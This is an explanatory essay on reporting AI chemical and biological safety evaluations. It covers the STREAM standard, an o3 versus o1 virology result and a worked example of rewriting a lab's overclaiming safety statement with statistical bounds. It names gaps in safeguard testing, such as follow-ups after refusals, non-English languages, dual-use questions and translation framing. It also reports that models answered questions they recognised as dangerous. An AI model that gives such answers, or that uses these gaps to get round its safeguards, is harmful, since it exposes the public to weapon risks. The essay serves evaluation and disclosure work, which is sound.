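*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in one or more of the reports, but no single evaluation came close to that total. The best evaluation in the Claude report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three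 developers said what evidence would show that its conclusions were wrong.

One of their cases shows how an omission can lead to a false null result. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on virology troubleshooting, using questions with one correct choice each. Both models scored 59%, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers also needed to know that an easy format can hide a difference between two strong models.

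All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has changed anything. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so a typical report from that period was probably worse. Developers may have improved their reports since then.

### Rewriting "The model does not give dangerous advice"

Suppose that a laboratory sends a chatbot 300 prompts in English, each in a new conversation, and finds no failures. Its report says, "The model does not give dangerous advice." (The laboratory and its figures are invented.)

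The writer should replace "dangerous advice" with a description of what the testers asked. All 300 prompts openly requested help with making poisons or explosives. A chatbot also gives dangerous advice if it tells an unvaccinated person that it is safe to take the bus during a measles outbreak, even though the person asked a reasonable question. None of the 300 prompts could have revealed this kind of failure.

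It also needs the result and a bound. By the rule of three, 300 clean trials put the rate of failures below 1% with 95% confidence, but only if the testers would have noticed every failure. Suppose that a computer program graded the answers. To check it, the laboratory gives it 50 answers that experts consider dangerous, and it flags 40 of them, or 80%. If the chatbot gives dangerous answers at a rate *p*, the program will flag them at a rate of 0.8*p*. The test therefore shows that 0.8*p* is below 1%, which means that *p* is below 1% / 0.8, or 1.25%. (The 80% is an estimate too, so a careful laboratory would allow for error in it.)

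The 1.25% bound depends on assumptions about the prompts. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes NIST guidance that a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions may differ from its accuracy on the wider population of questions, and that the two need separate calculations. For the fixed set, the laboratory can report that the program flagged none of the 300 answers. The bound covers all requests of this kind, so it holds only if the 300 prompts are typical of such requests and the trials are independent, which is doubtful if one employee wrote all the prompts in an afternoon.

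The laboratory should then list the omissions and say, for each one, which way it probably biases the result and what test would show whether it does.

| Not tested | Rate compared with the tested prompts | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up messages after a refusal | Higher, because the user gets more attempts | Repeat the 300 requests with up to ten follow-ups each |
| Questions that could have a harmless purpose | Probably higher, because the chatbot has less reason to refuse | Ask 300 such questions and have chemists grade the answers |
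| Other languages | Probably higher, if safety training was mostly in English | Repeat the requests in the languages that users speak, with native speakers as graders |
| Bad advice to people who mean no harm | Unknown | Have doctors grade answers to real health questions |

Some evidence supports the second row. Scale AI wrote 600 chemistry questions that could serve either good or bad purposes, and tested about 30 advanced models on them. FedScoop reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Many of those answers may have been harmless, but the finding suggests that a chatbot's refusal of openly harmful requests is a poor guide to how it treats ambiguous ones.

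A reader could also make the opposite mistake and take 1.25% as the share of all conversations that go wrong. If one message in 1,000 is a request of the kind tested, 1.25% of those requests is one message in 80,000. The report should say "of such requests" wherever it gives the percentage.

The laboratory could now write:

> We sent the March version of the model 300 requests in English for help making poisons or explosives, each in a new conversation, and found no dangerous answers. Our grading program catches about 80% of such answers. If the requests are typical and the trials independent, we can say with 95% confidence that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1.25% of such requests. We did not test follow-up messages, other languages or questions that could have a harmless purpose, and we expect the rate to be higher for all three. Repeating the requests with up to ten follow-ups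 each would show how much follow-ups change the rate, but other languages and questions that could be harmless would need separate tests. We also did not test whether the model gives harmful advice to people who ask in good faith, such as patients. We have no evidence either way, and doctors would have to grade the model's answers to real health questions to provide it.

This is too long for a headline or the first line of a summary. Since journalists and chatbots tend to drop conditions when they shorten a text, the laboratory should write the short version itself: "In 300 single-message requests in English for help making poisons or explosives, we found no dangerous answers. We did not test longer conversations." This version uses the past tense, gives the number of trials and states the omission that matters most for a public chat service.

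### Which omissions to state

An author can't list everything a test left out, so a good rule is to state an omission if the missing information could change the reader's decision.

Suppose a company will put the chatbot on its website only if it gives dangerous answers to fewer than 2% of harmful requests. The laboratory's bound of 1.25% meets that condition. If follow-up messages could plausibly raise the rate to 5%, the company might decide against the chatbot, so the laboratory should state next to the result that it left them out. The laboratory also left out prompts with spelling mistakes. If it has good reason to think these change the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the company would make the same decision either way, and the laboratory can mention the omission in an appendix.

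A stricter company might require a rate below 0.5%. The laboratory's result doesn't meet that standard even for single messages, so it would be most useful to tell this company that the test was too small. With a grader that catches 80% of dangerous answers, the laboratory would need about 750 clean trials (3 / (0.8 × 0.005)).

The rule requires authors to know who will read the report and why. They can at least say whose decision they had in mind, for example "We wrote this for companies that run public chat services." A hospital reading that report will then know that its own questions may need a different test. McCaslin and colleagues similarly require developers to name the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI capabilities that concern them.

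Authors also have to judge how large an unmeasured effect could be, and a developer that wants to sell its model has an incentive to call the effect small. Outside experts could review that judgement, as Barnett and Thiergart propose for the assumptions behind safety claims. If the authors have no basis for an estimate, they should state the omission, because they can't rule out that it would change the decision.

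### Objections to caveats

Readers may ignore a long list of caveats. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said policymakers have little time or technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only for the main points. This is a good reason to put the two or three omissions that affect a decision in the same paragraph as the result, and the rest in an appendix. The appendix would still have readers, since the interviews suggest that evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do. It needn't take long to write. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

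Another complaint is that caveats protect the author without informing anyone. For example, "No evaluation can rule out every risk" is true of every evaluation, so a reader learns nothing about this one, yet the developer can cite it after almost any accident. Authors can catch such sentences by asking whether they would be equally true in a report on a different test. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by making their questions concrete. They would ask about the experience of the people who wrote a test's questions, for instance, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test.

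Specific caveats can be self-serving too. A developer could bury one serious omission among thirty trivial ones, and every item on the list would be true. A checklist won't prevent this, because a reviewer who only ticks boxes will see that the serious omission is listed and give full marks. The reviewer has to ask which omissions could change a decision and whether the author made those easy to find.

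A precise description of a test helps readers recognize omissions that the laboratory didn't think to list. Suppose researchers discover next year that chatbots give dangerous advice when a user asks them to translate it from an old book. Readers of the rewritten report will see that the laboratory made direct requests in English, and can infer that it probably never tried this. The original sentence, "The model does not give dangerous advice", would falsely reassure them. A laboratory could also publish how many of the serious problems in its earlier models involved something it had neither tested nor listed as untested. If the answer were four out of ten, readers would have a rough idea of how much to allow for unknown omissions in the next report.

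Some omissions are unsafe to publish. A developer that writes that it has never tested its safeguards in Icelandic tells attackers where to start. STREAM allows developers to withhold hazardous details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Developers may also black out parts of a sample question. They often keep the rest of a test private so that future models can't learn the answers, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example keeps many of the benefits of secrecy and gives outsiders valuable information about the test.

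Under this arrangement, readers have to trust the independent body, and knowing that an institute has seen the withheld details won't help a company decide whether to use the model. The institute could add its own judgement, such as "The omitted tests would not change our view that the model is suitable for public use." If it can't honestly write that, the developer should run the missing tests before release and publish the omission together with the results.
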